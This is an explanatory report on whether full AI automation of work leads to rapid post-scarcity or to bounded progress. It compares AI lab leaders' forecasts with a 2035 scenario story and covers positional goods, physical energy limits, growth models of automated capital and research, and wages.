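# After AI automates most work: rapid post-scarcity or bounded progress?

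## What are the two trajectories?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It could take the form of software and robots that do nearly all the work people are now paid to do. Forecasters who take this possibility seriously disagree sharply about what would follow. Some expect explosive growth, cures for most diseases and plenty for everyone within a decade or two. Others expect machines to replace workers and soldiers while science and medicine advance only moderately. A few people would then hold great power over a population that the economy no longer needs and that is not much healthier than before.

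Full automation means that machines can do every economically useful task more cheaply than people. Near-full automation leaves people a small share of the tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can learn and carry out almost any intellectual task that humans can. Superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including research. Explosive growth means world output rising by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in under three years, compared with about twenty-three years at 3%.

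Post-scarcity is a condition in which most people can have most of the goods and services they want for almost no money or work. An economy that produced enormous amounts would not qualify if the output went to a few owners. This report uses "bounded progress" as a convenient label for futures in which machines take over labour but science and medicine advance far less than forecasts of abundance assume. Neither trajectory is a single agreed theory, and many people accept one part of a trajectory while rejecting another.

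### The premise both stories share

In autumn 2026, OpenAI published *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, as its author's own view and not the company's. The essay describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories better than human rivals who have AI to help them. Once human involvement only slows such a company down, its owners and managers have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems, and competition pushes other companies the same way. The essay leaves the outcome open. People might live very well off the machines' labour, a small group might hold extraordinary wealth and power, or everyone might lose influence together.

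Not every AI lab head accepts the premise that AI will automate most work. In *The Future is for Everyone*, his statement of Meta's philosophy, Zuckerberg argues that superintelligence will contribute more through invention than through automation. He says he doesn't understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He still forecasts an abundance that everyone can share, but one in which people keep working.

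### Rapid post-scarcity, in the words of the people building AI

The best-known forecasts of abundance come from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI; Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI models and a humanoid robot, Optimus.

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* gives the clearest account of how rapid post-scarcity could come about. People build the first million humanoid robots in the old-fashioned way. Those robots then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. As data centre production is automated, the cost of intelligence falls towards the cost of the electricity that runs it. Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and thinks that with both, people could in theory have anything else.

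He attaches large conditions. One is "good governance", which the essay mentions in parentheses. Another is solving the alignment problem, meaning finding a reliable way to make AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term. After that, he writes, superintelligence has to become cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Altman (2021) had been blunter about the downside in *Moore's Law for Everything*, predicting that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero and that most people would end up worse off than before if public policy did not adapt.

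Musk is less guarded. In late 2025 he predicted that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years, something people do the way they grow vegetables in the back garden, Fortune (2026) reported. He guessed that money would eventually stop mattering, provided that AI and robotics kept improving. On a podcast in January 2026 he also predicted medical care better than a US president now receives, and suggested that a limited lifespan is a programming problem. His answer to who pays is a "universal high income", which he proposed in 2024 and again in April 2026. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* explains that robots would push costs down so far that everyone could afford to live well. Fortune noted that in 2024 he gave no details of how the system would work. Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'* reports that he gave the benign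 outcome an 80% chance and treated the other as unpredictable.

Hassabis mostly talks about science. In June 2025 he told an interviewer that AGI could cure terrible diseases, lengthen healthy lives and find new energy sources, and that an era of "maximum human flourishing" would begin in 2030 "if that all happens" (Fortune (2025) carried the remarks). By February 2026 he was speaking of "radical abundance" and a golden era of discovery in 10 or 15 years' time, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*. The two dates are compatible if the era begins in 2030 and takes a while to flower, but the later statement is the more cautious one. Then in July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, put AGI "probably only a few short years away". The Decoder reported that he also repeated an earlier claim: ten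 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, arriving ten times faster. The same essay, in a passage that Reece (2026) reproduced, asks what new economic models would help everyone thrive in a post-scarcity world. Hassabis asks this as an open question and does not offer a model. (Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote the fullest medical version of this future, and Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes it as the world if everything goes right.)

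These men see unreleased systems and know the engineering, so their forecasts deserve some weight. But they also raise money on the strength of the future they describe, and except for Altman's robot loop, they mostly describe that future without showing how it would come about. Economists whom Fortune consulted about Musk's timetable agreed with parts of it. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania also expects full-scale automation but doubts the date, because robots remain expensive and highly specialised, and because the easy improvements have already been made in two centuries of building machines. Samuel Solomon of Temple University doubts that there would be the political will to pay for a basic income, even if one were needed.

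### Bounded progress, in a story

For the other trajectory the handiest illustration is a piece of speculative narrative. Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025), in *A Medium Scenario*, answered a call for alternatives to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Their story runs to 2035. They wrote it to illustrate a plausible future and not to forecast one, and they expected to be wrong about details and quite possibly about bigger things. (They did make one firm prediction, that AI with large effects, if not superintelligence, was nearly certain within five to ten years.)

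In the story, the easy gains from training models to reason step by step run out during 2025. AI agents keep getting more reliable and handling longer tasks until both problems are more or less solved. Raw intelligence, the ability to solve hard and unfamiliar problems, barely improves. In spring 2027 about 4% of people are still clearly smarter than the best models, and each further gain takes enormous amounts of computing. This hardly affects employment, because few jobs need exceptional intelligence. Agents take over most office work, and by that summer firms have practically stopped hiring people for it. AI research does need exceptional intelligence, so people still do most of it, and the models never bootstrap themselves to greater intelligence.

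Robots take over manual work next. In the winter of 2028–29 a company releases the first reliable general-purpose humanoid robot. Its engineers have trained the control model in simulation and then on several hundred robots practising in warehouses, which pool what they learn, sometimes several times a day. With minor exceptions the robots can do any task a person can. In February 2029, as unemployment reaches 15%, the US president signs a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult. By autumn a robot often rents for less than the salary of the worker it replaces, and the economy is growing by 20% a year. Unemployment reaches 25% by the end of the year.

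No one stages a coup, because the heads of the largest AI companies already get most of what they want from the government, which still has the stealth fighters and nuclear weapons and would respond to a violent attempt to get more. A subtler way for them to gain power is through a social network filled with AI-generated content, where most people spend most of their free time. During the 2028 election, the network's owner sells one presidential campaign extremely persuasive personalised advertising and sells its rival ineffective advertising.

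By 2035 a stable oligarchy is in charge. Ordinary Americans live in reasonable comfort, since this costs little and enough powerful people would object to letting them starve. A third nominally have jobs, and perhaps a fifth of those do anything like real work. Robots build and staff automated laboratories that test countless drugs. AIs with encyclopaedic knowledge usually direct the work, though occasionally a very smart human does. Medicine advances three times faster than in the mid-2020s, and the pace is rising. Cures for most cancers and treatments that slow ageing look likely within a decade. Stopping ageing looks doubtful because it would take nanotechnology, which neither the machines nor the remaining human geniuses can deliver in this scenario.

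This story sets only a mild limit on medical progress. At three times the old pace, a decade brings about thirty years' worth of mid-2020s progress, and more if the pace keeps rising. The story is the best-known illustration of bounded progress, and a really bleak version would have to assume slower progress than it does.

The other is that nearly everything depends on the ceiling on machine intelligence. In the discussion under the post, one author called that ceiling plausible but far from certain, and attributed it to a shortage of computing power, because high intelligence might need more than anyone can supply. A reader objected that the story's automated laboratories would keep discovery going regardless, and asked how human brains make discoveries if no feasible machine can. The objection has some force against a permanent ceiling, but much less against one that lasts fifteen or twenty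 years, which would be long enough for the politics of the story to play out.

People could also limit AI progress deliberately. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, because something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Altman said this was not a natural position for him to be excited about, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. The proposal also suggests that OpenAI does not believe its models have hit the wall in *A Medium Scenario*. Such limits would leave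 most automation of ordinary jobs untouched but might slow the research that the abundance forecasts rely on.

### Four questions inside each story

Each story answers four separate questions at once, and a reader who finds one answer convincing can easily come away believing the rest.

The two trajectories differ least in how much work machines do. *A Medium Scenario* stops at near-full automation because human geniuses can still earn money doing the hardest intellectual work. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and people to invent new ones, which might look as fake to us as our jobs would to a medieval farmer.

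*How fast does output grow?* O'Neill and colleagues found estimates ranging from a few per cent of extra GDP over a decade to explosive growth, and traced most of the gap to whether the forecaster expects AGI. The 20% annual growth in *A Medium Scenario* falls short of explosive, but it would nearly triple the economy in six years. People in that scenario still face limits on science and influence, but hardly any on everyday goods such as groceries.

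*How fast do science and medicine advance?* At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis himself separated this question from automation. He argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate, partly because a machine can check the answer, while a chemist may have to make a compound and test it, which takes longer. He also thought that current systems could not come up with a good question or hypothesis.

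*Who holds power?* At the same event, Hassabis said "we may be in a post-scarcity world" after AGI, but also that he did not know whether the right institutions existed to distribute the new wealth fairly. Owners who need nothing from the public might or might not keep providing for it, however fast the economy grows.

The answers can combine in ways that neither story describes:

| Future | Work automated | Growth of output | Science and medicine | Power |
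|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid post-scarcity | Full or near-full | Explosive | Very fast | Widely shared |
| Bounded progress, as in the 2035 story | Near-full | About 20% a year | Three times the mid-2020s pace | A stable oligarchy |
| Rich, unequal and medically stagnant | Full | Explosive | Little faster than now | A few owners |
| Healthy but powerless | Near-full | Fast | Very fast | A few rulers |
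| Modest and shared | Near-full | Moderate | Moderate | Widely shared |

Robots could make society rich without advancing medicine, simply by making more of what people already know how to make. Factories that build factories can multiply the supply of houses, cars, meals and weapons without anyone understanding Alzheimer's disease any better. If a small group owns the factories, economic output could boom, but how much most people gain would depend on what the owners choose to share.

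In the healthy but powerless future, AI automates research easily, but sharing power proves difficult. Many cures are cheap to copy once found, so a ruling group could hand them out as readily as the oligarchs of 2035 hand out a basic income, and for the same reasons. In the modest and shared future, machines do the work, growth settles at a rate familiar to earlier generations, and voters keep enough control over taxation to share the proceeds widely.

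The four answers do influence one another. For instance, faster research should raise growth, and a group that owns most of the machines will get its way in politics more easily. The strength of these links is a question for economics, biology and political history, but people who tell either story tend to assume the links.

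## Which goods could become abundant, and which would stay scarce?

People mean at least three things by post-scarcity. Some mean only that everyone will have the basics, such as food, shelter and ordinary medical care. Others mean that most goods will cost next to nothing, which is roughly what Altman and Musk have in mind. A few talk as if nothing would be scarce any more, and the finite size of the planet is a problem only for this last view. A limited supply makes a good expensive only when people want more of it than there is. The sea holds a finite amount of salt, for example, but salt is cheap enough to spread on icy roads.

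Another objection to the term "post-scarcity" is that economists call a resource scarce whenever its price is above zero, so electricity at a hundredth of today's price would still count as scarce. An automated economy would still have prices, and what a household could buy would still depend on its income. "Material abundance" would be a more accurate name. Living standards in rich countries are already roughly twenty times what they were before the Industrial Revolution. That would have sounded like post-scarcity to anyone in 1800, but prices still limit what people buy.

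### Needs that growth can satisfy, and needs that it can't

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours' situation. They feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs lifts them above other people. Keynes thought absolute needs might soon be satisfied, in the sense that people would prefer to devote their remaining energies to non-economic purposes. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living.

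In 1930, Keynes predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and that a fifteen-hour week would satisfy most people's urge to work. He assumed no important wars or increase in population. The world then went through its worst war, and its population roughly quadrupled.

The fifteen-hour week has not arrived. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to the unequal distribution of productivity gains, most of which went to the well-off after working hours stopped falling in the 1980s. Keynes's own distinction suggests a second explanation, which the economist Fred Hirsch developed in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976).

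What Hirsch called the positional economy covers goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are either scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense or get crowded as more people use them, according to the definition his son Donald Hirsch reproduces in *Note Biografiche*. Encyclopedia.com's entry *positional economy* gives top jobs, desirable neighbourhoods and front seats at the opera as examples. Routledge, which publishes Hirsch's book, contrasts a Rembrandt with a flushing toilet. Even if rising productivity gives everybody a toilet, it can't make everybody president of the company.

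Competition for positional goods can use up the gains from growth elsewhere. Donald Hirsch described two-earner households in London competing for well-placed houses, road space and nannies. He argued that once most women have jobs, an individual woman has little choice but to work too. *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?*, from CUSP, a research centre on sustainable prosperity, mentions the economist Robert Frank's term for similar competition among the rich, a consumers' "arms race". If such competition is a large part of why people still work long hours, cheaper goods alone won't lead them to work less.

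The blog post *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) accepts that not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons or a child at Harvard, but calls Hirsch's conclusions needlessly gloomy. One reason for less gloom is that many goods are only partly positional. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put its course materials online, it stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. Anyone can now have the lectures, but places in the class, and the prestige of having had one, are as scarce as before.

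### What limits each kind of good once labour is free

Manufactured goods are the most likely to become abundant, but free labour would not immediately make them free. Using data from dozens of countries since 1965, Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, estimated that labour accounts for about 44% of the value of output, energy for 2%, and other capital, such as machines and buildings, for 54%. If firms stopped paying wages but kept making everything the same way, their costs would fall by less than half.

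A fall of 99% would require cheap machines too. That is possible, because much of a machine's cost is the wages of the people who built it and made its parts. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on production after automation, argues that the limit would then be how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time of physical output at roughly a year. At that pace, output would grow a hundredfold in less than seven years. The price of a car would then consist mostly of energy, raw materials, the land under the factory and whatever profit the machines' owners could charge.

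Some raw materials may stay scarce even if most become abundant. Abbot and Malani compiled figures for 18 resources, most of them from about 1960 onwards, and found that use grew at very different rates. Use of aluminium grew by 4.6% a year, while use of lead grew by 1% and tin by 0.8%. Resource prices have stayed largely constant for decades despite growing demand, which suggests that manufacturers are good at finding substitutes and miners at finding ore. Gold and silver may be harder. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* made a quick calculation that extracting today's output of the two metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Electronics makers would use less gold as its price rose, but some elements would stay expensive even if labour were cheap.

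Anyone can already copy software and films at almost no cost, but people still pay for them because the law lets owners exclude anyone who doesn't. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that an abundant digital good can be nearly free and immensely beneficial, while a monopolised input can be expensive and leave people worse off. AI services also use chips and electricity every time they run, so an AI doctor would have a cost per patient, while an extra copy of a film has almost none.

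Robots could make buildings cheap, and builders can stack many homes on one plot, so housing can grow even though land can't. The world has already increased output with little extra land. By Abbot and Malani's figures, land use grew by only 0.07% a year between 1960 and 2016, while output per unit of land grew by 3.85% a year, or about eightfold over the period. But where planning rules forbid towers, housing is scarce in Hirsch's "socially imposed" sense, and a vote could change that. Views of Sydney Harbour would stay scarce even if the rules changed, because there isn't room for everyone to have one.

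Health depends on knowledge as well as labour, because a treatment must be discovered before robots can administer it. Once discovered, many treatments can be produced in quantity like other manufactured goods, and one person's recovery from pneumonia doesn't require anyone else to stay ill.

Security is partly relative. Better buildings and cheaper food protect people from fire and famine without making anyone else less safe, but protection against other people depends on how strong the guards are compared with the attackers. If robots halve the cost of both, people may end up no safer.

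Ruan also lists human attention and care among the things that may stay scarce after artificial general intelligence. A robot may be an excellent nurse, but anyone who wants a human nurse or a human audience needs other people's time, and automation doesn't add hours to the day.

### A household with cheap goods and fixed land

In a simple example, identical households each have an income of 100 and spend 50 on manufactured goods and 50 on land. Both prices start at 1, so every household has 50 units of each. The supply of land is fixed at 50 units per household.

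Now the price of goods falls by 99%, and everyone's income doubles. Households go on spending half their income on each.

| | Income | Price of goods | Goods bought | Price of land | Land bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| After, with income doubled | 200 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 2 | 50 |
| After, for one household whose income did not rise | 100 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 2 | 25 |

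The typical household can buy 200 times as many goods as before but no more land. At the old price of land, each household would have tried to buy 100 units, but there were only 50 per household, so households bid the price up until it doubled.

The household left behind has 100 times as many factory-made goods but half as much land. It may have to move somewhere smaller or further out, though a household that owned its plot from the start could stay. The quantity of goods a household can afford depends on its income and on technology, while the amount of land it can afford depends on its income compared with everyone else's.

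How much richer people have become here depends on which prices are used. The typical household's consumption has risen about a hundredfold at the old prices but has only doubled at the new ones, because goods are now so cheap that 10,000 units are worth no more than the land.

Spending also might not stay evenly split between goods and land. If people wanted only ten times as many goods as before, each person would spend 5 on goods and have 195 left to bid for land. The price of land would rise to 3.90, and each person would still have 50 units of it. As factories satisfy more of what people want, more money goes into competing for things factories can't make.

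In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy (2022) uses similar reasoning to make a general case against endless growth. He supposes that half of the economy depends on physical resources that have stopped growing, while the economy as a whole still grows tenfold each century. Physical goods would then make up 5% of spending after 100 years and 0.5% after 200, so food, energy and materials would become practically free. Murphy finds this absurd for necessities, since one person could afford to buy the whole supply and raise the price.

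He is right about land in the example, and its share of spending does not shrink. The argument is weaker for food, because people can eat only so much. If farms could comfortably produce more than that, competing growers would have to sell at close to cost.

### Is the whole idea a distraction?

Some critics dismiss the idea of post-scarcity. They expect space, energy, status, security, health and long life to stay scarce permanently. They also argue that production was never the real obstacle, since the world is already rich enough to give everyone a decent standard of living. People still die of preventable causes while others buy nicer cars, even though about $5,000 is enough to save a life. Rich people also keep working hard, and the critics think cheaper goods won't stop people from competing for money, power and status or finding meaning in their jobs. They also complain that nobody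 has a plan for getting the abundance to ordinary people.

Health fits that list least well. People can always find a use for more space or energy, but a healthy person needs only enough care to stay healthy. Long lives might still make space scarcer if people kept having many children.

The claim about the past is also too sweeping. Life expectancy has risen greatly, and growth did reach the poor. Saving a life costs as much as $5,000 today partly because earlier generations used up cheaper opportunities. By one defender's rough estimates, American famine relief in Russia saved several million people in 1921–23 at around $300 each in today's money, and smallpox eradication around 1970 probably cost less than $1,000 per life saved. This history is good evidence that more wealth can help the poor, but it is less reassuring about a fully automated economy, because the poor of the last two centuries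 shared in growth mostly as workers whom employers needed.

Some defenders of abundance would call it close to utopia if 1% of people owned nearly everything and the rest had food, housing, free time and the materials for their hobbies. Their disagreement with critics is about status and purpose, and more output can't settle it. The defenders think people can get both from family, friends and local circles, as most people did for most of history. The critics think people need to feel valuable to society at large, and that AI would take this away.

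### How far away are the physical ceilings?

Energy is the clearest measure of how much an economy on Earth could produce. Murphy puts human energy use at about 18 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. This waste heat is now about one ten-thousandth of the heat from sunlight. If energy use grew at 2.3% a year, which Murphy takes as typical of the past century, it would exceed the total sunlight striking Earth in just over 400 years.

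The planet would become uninhabitable before that. Abbot and Malani cite climate models in which extra heating of between 10% and a little over 21% of incoming sunlight sets off a runaway greenhouse, with surface temperatures near the boiling point of water. Their formula puts this about 300 years away at the same growth rate and implies a ceiling on energy use of very roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times what people used in 2000. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) found that on Earth-like planets in general, energy use growing by about 1% a year would end habitable conditions within about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from the star or from the planet.

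There is plenty of energy to collect. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the energy the economy captures by about 3,000 times, and solar power in space by another billion times. The estimate for Earth is generous. It amounts to nearly a third of all the sunlight that strikes the planet (3,000 times today's 18 terawatts), so collecting it would mean covering much of the surface with panels.

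Even a thousandfold increase in world energy use would give each of the world's 8 billion people over two megawatts, about the full output of a large wind turbine. That is far more than anyone needs for a comfortable house, good food and medical care. Finite energy is therefore a poor reason to doubt that everyone's basic needs could be met or that most goods could become nearly free.

The heat problem matters more for the speed of the rapid trajectory. If energy use rose in step with output at 30% a year, it would grow a thousandfold in about 26 years. If output doubled every year, this would take ten years. Efficiency gains would slow the rise somewhat. Output per unit of energy grew by 1.2% a year between 1965 and 2020. Murphy argues that efficiency also has limits, since electric motors already turn 80–90% of their energy into motion and the best lamps are within a factor of three of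 the theoretical maximum. Abbot and Malani answer that a product's value doesn't depend simply on the energy it takes, since a new pill against dementia would add enormous value for hardly any energy. Moving heavy industry into space would avoid the heat problem altogether. An explosively growing economy would have to make that move, slow down or shift towards products that need little energy within a few decades of taking off.

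## Why might automating labour make output grow explosively?

An automated economy would have to grow far faster than the world economy ever has to reach the planet's heat limits within decades. The usual argument that it could grow that fast starts from a shortage of people.

A firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of workers to run them. In a standard textbook model, where a third of all income goes to the owners of machines and the rest to workers, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. Savings can buy more machines but not more workers, so a country that starts investing more grows faster for a while and then slows down again. If robots and AI could do the workers' jobs, savings could buy more labour as well as more machines.

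### Output in proportion to machines

Once machines can do everything that workers do, output is proportional to the stock of capital:

Y = AK

Y is a year's output, K is the value of all machines, buildings, robots and computers, and A is output per unit of capital. In their review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

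Suppose people invest a share s of output, and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year. Investment adds sAK to the capital stock and wear removes dK, so capital grows at the rate sA − d. Output grows at the same rate. With 5% of capital wearing out each year, growth looks like this:

| Share of output invested | A = 1/3 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3% a year | 20% a year |
| 50% | 11.7% a year | 45% a year |

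With A at 1/3, capital is worth three years' output, roughly as it is today. The 3.3% in the first column is about as fast as the world economy already grows, so automation doesn't have to speed up growth by itself. But in the automated economy, raising investment from 25% to 50% of output lifts growth to 11.7% and keeps it there. Today, the boost from extra investment would fade because there would soon be too few workers to run the extra machines.

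Even so, an economy with A at 1/3 that invested all its output would grow by 28% a year, just short of explosive. Explosive growth therefore needs cheaper machines, including robots, or heavier use of them, such as running factories all night. But A could also start out below 1/3, because today's figure counts the output of people, who aren't part of the capital stock. A factory that replaces a hundred workers with a hundred expensive robots needs more capital to make the same goods.

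It is unclear whether people would invest half of what they produce, though the returns would be much higher than they are today. If capital earns a third of output today, a machine brings in about 11% of its value a year, or 6% after wear. If capital earned all of the output, the return after wear would be 28%. Higher returns encourage people to save more, but they also let people reach a given target by saving less, and Trammell and Korinek conclude that the saving rate could rise or fall.

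Automation would also move income from workers to owners, who tend to save more. Suppose workers receive 60% of income and save a tenth of it, while owners save half of theirs. The economy then saves 26% of its income. If owners received all the income and still saved half, it would save 50%.

During this shift, while workers' savings still pay for part of the investment, firms that replace workers quickly shrink one of their own sources of funds. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, use the term "automation breakaway" for the point at which savings from machine income alone can pay for further automation. They show that another round of automation can strengthen this self-financing even if it lowers output, as long as it moves enough income to the owners of machines.

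### Steady growth and accelerating growth

With fixed technology, the automated economy grows at a steady rate. Growth of 45% a year would transform the world within a decade, but the rate would still be 45% in the tenth year. Growth accelerates only if technology (A) keeps improving, because each generation of machines then reproduces faster than the last. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

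How soon growth becomes explosive therefore depends heavily on the pace of technological progress. Suppose the economy invests half its output and starts with A at 1/3. Output growth then passes 30% after about 22 years if technology raises A by 3% a year, and after about 72 years if it raises A by 1% a year.

These calculations assume that only machines are scarce. Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy in which natural resources earn a fixed 5% of income. As machines multiply, they share the same land and minerals, so growth gradually fades unless technology improves. With technological progress, long-run growth equals the rate of progress divided by the resource share. Progress of 1% a year would eventually support growth of 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% in today's economy, where labour is also scarce. Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will impose a hard limit soon,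 since resources earn less than 5% of world income and their share isn't noticeably rising.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, reports that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth when AI can replace people in most or all tasks. The table above suggests, however, that growth stays ordinary even under full automation if machines are expensive and saving rates are ordinary.

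Sceptics can point out that computing power has already grown billions of times over without making output explode. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that this is because computers could do only a small part of the economy's work. Doubling a country's population tends to double its output, once people have built the extra equipment, because every kind of work expands together. Adding computers meant more arithmetic while everything else stayed the same. By his estimate, each doubling of computing power brought the computer industry about a fifth of a doubling in revenue. He expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI learns to do the rest of the work. This explains the past well, but it also means that a few hard-to-automate tasks could keep the fraction low.

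### When machines do the research too

How fast technology improves depends on research, and machines might take that over as well. Economists describe research with an idea production function:

new ideas per year = q × R^a × Q^b

R is research effort, Q is the stock of ideas, and q is a constant. The exponent a is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b shows whether earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder. If b is below 1, it takes more and more research effort to keep the stock of ideas growing by the same percentage each year.

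The evidence puts b well below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, draws on estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the American economy since 1930, which amount to an a of 0.75 and a b of −1.4. With these values, research effort has to rise about ninefold each time technology doubles to keep progress at the same pace. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by only 1.25% a year.

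If AI could do the research, which is a separate question, better technology would increase the number of researchers. More efficient software would let the same chips run more copies of an AI scientist, and a richer economy could buy more chips. If each doubling of technology doubled the number of artificial researchers, new ideas would arrive in proportion to Q^(a+b), and progress would accelerate when a + b was greater than 1. With the figures above, a + b is −0.65, so progress would slow down. Each doubling of technology would double the number of researchers, but steady growth would require nine times as many.

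Some fields look much more promising than the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek note that the number of people working on semiconductors has grown only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency has required just 15% more effort. They also cite a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who estimated that the computing needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved every year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than this efficiency. Both figures would put a + b above 1. However, chip and software engineers borrow ideas and tools from other fields, so their own efforts may account for less of the progress. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the returns to software research may be high enough for accelerating growth but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

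Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration alone at roughly 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements, and they aren't independent of the mathematical work by Davidson and co-authors below, because two of the same researchers helped develop it.

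Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could produce a burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has now, and the stock of chips has been doubling roughly every ten months.

The case for acceleration becomes much stronger when machines do both the research and the production. Research effort can then grow as factories build more computers, even before technology improves. If research effort grew at 11.7% a year along with the rest of the automated economy, the same idea production function would eventually give technological progress of about 3.7% a year instead of 1.25%. Better technology would speed up the factories, which would produce research machines faster. Trammell and Korinek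 find that in this case growth accelerates without limit however hard ideas are to find, so long as natural resources don't constrain it.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out the condition for explosive growth in an economy with many research sectors. Discoveries in one sector help the others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assume that AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the equations becomes infinite at a definite date. Real output can't become infinite, so the result is better read as growth that speeds up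 until something outside the model stops it. The result also depends on recent trends continuing.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds much more moderate growth in an economy where AI can do all production and all science. Output grows in step with "compute", his term for the computing resources that do the work, including the energy behind physical tasks. Automated science raises that growth rate by about a third if ideas get harder to find as quickly as the Bloom team estimates, so compute growth of 10% a year would give output growth of about 13%.

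Restrepo finds no explosion in output because he takes the growth of compute as given. Davidson and co-authors let rising output pay for more research, which raises output again. An economy growing faster could surely build chips faster too, at least for a while, so Restrepo's result isn't much evidence against an explosion. He says himself that an explosion would require compute to grow explosively.

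In other models, automating research adds less to growth or even slows it. If many experiments have to run one after another, additional researchers soon have little to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse tried an extreme version of this, in which ten million times as much research effort raises technological progress from 1.5% to just under 20% a year. That is still very fast, but it doesn't allow for ideas getting harder to find. In one of the models Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described in 2019, partly automating research slows growth because new inventions replace old ones before inventors can earn back their costs.

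### What happens to wages?

Over the past two centuries, automation has accompanied steady growth and rising wages. Aghion and his co-authors give the standard explanation. Production requires many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and when it is below 1, every task is essential.

As machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate on the rest. If the elasticity is one half and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, each worker's effective contribution grows by about 2% a year. This is close to the growth rate in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution.

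*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) examines what happens when machines can do every work task. According to Trammell and Korinek, wages in its model rise at first, then fall and stay low.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose all tasks are alike, the elasticity is one half, and a machine does exactly as much as a worker in any task it can do. People with no machines earn a wage of 1. When plentiful machines can do half the tasks, the wage rises to 4, and when they can do 90%, it rises to 100. Once machines can do every task, an extra worker adds no more than an extra machine does, so the wage drops back to 1. The economy can still grow quickly and steadily after this, as described earlier. Korinek and Suh also found that wages can collapse before machines can do every task, if automation spreads faster than people can build the machines. How low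 real wages would end up is very uncertain, and Trammell and Korinek point out that past data can't be used to determine it.

Restrepo more optimistically concludes that total wages would never fall below their pre-AGI level. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. Since competitive markets already put workers where they produce the most, the group must be earning at least as much outside the zone. Wages depend on how much compute it would take to replace each worker. This caps wages but also keeps them above zero, because compute that replaces a worker can't be used for something else.

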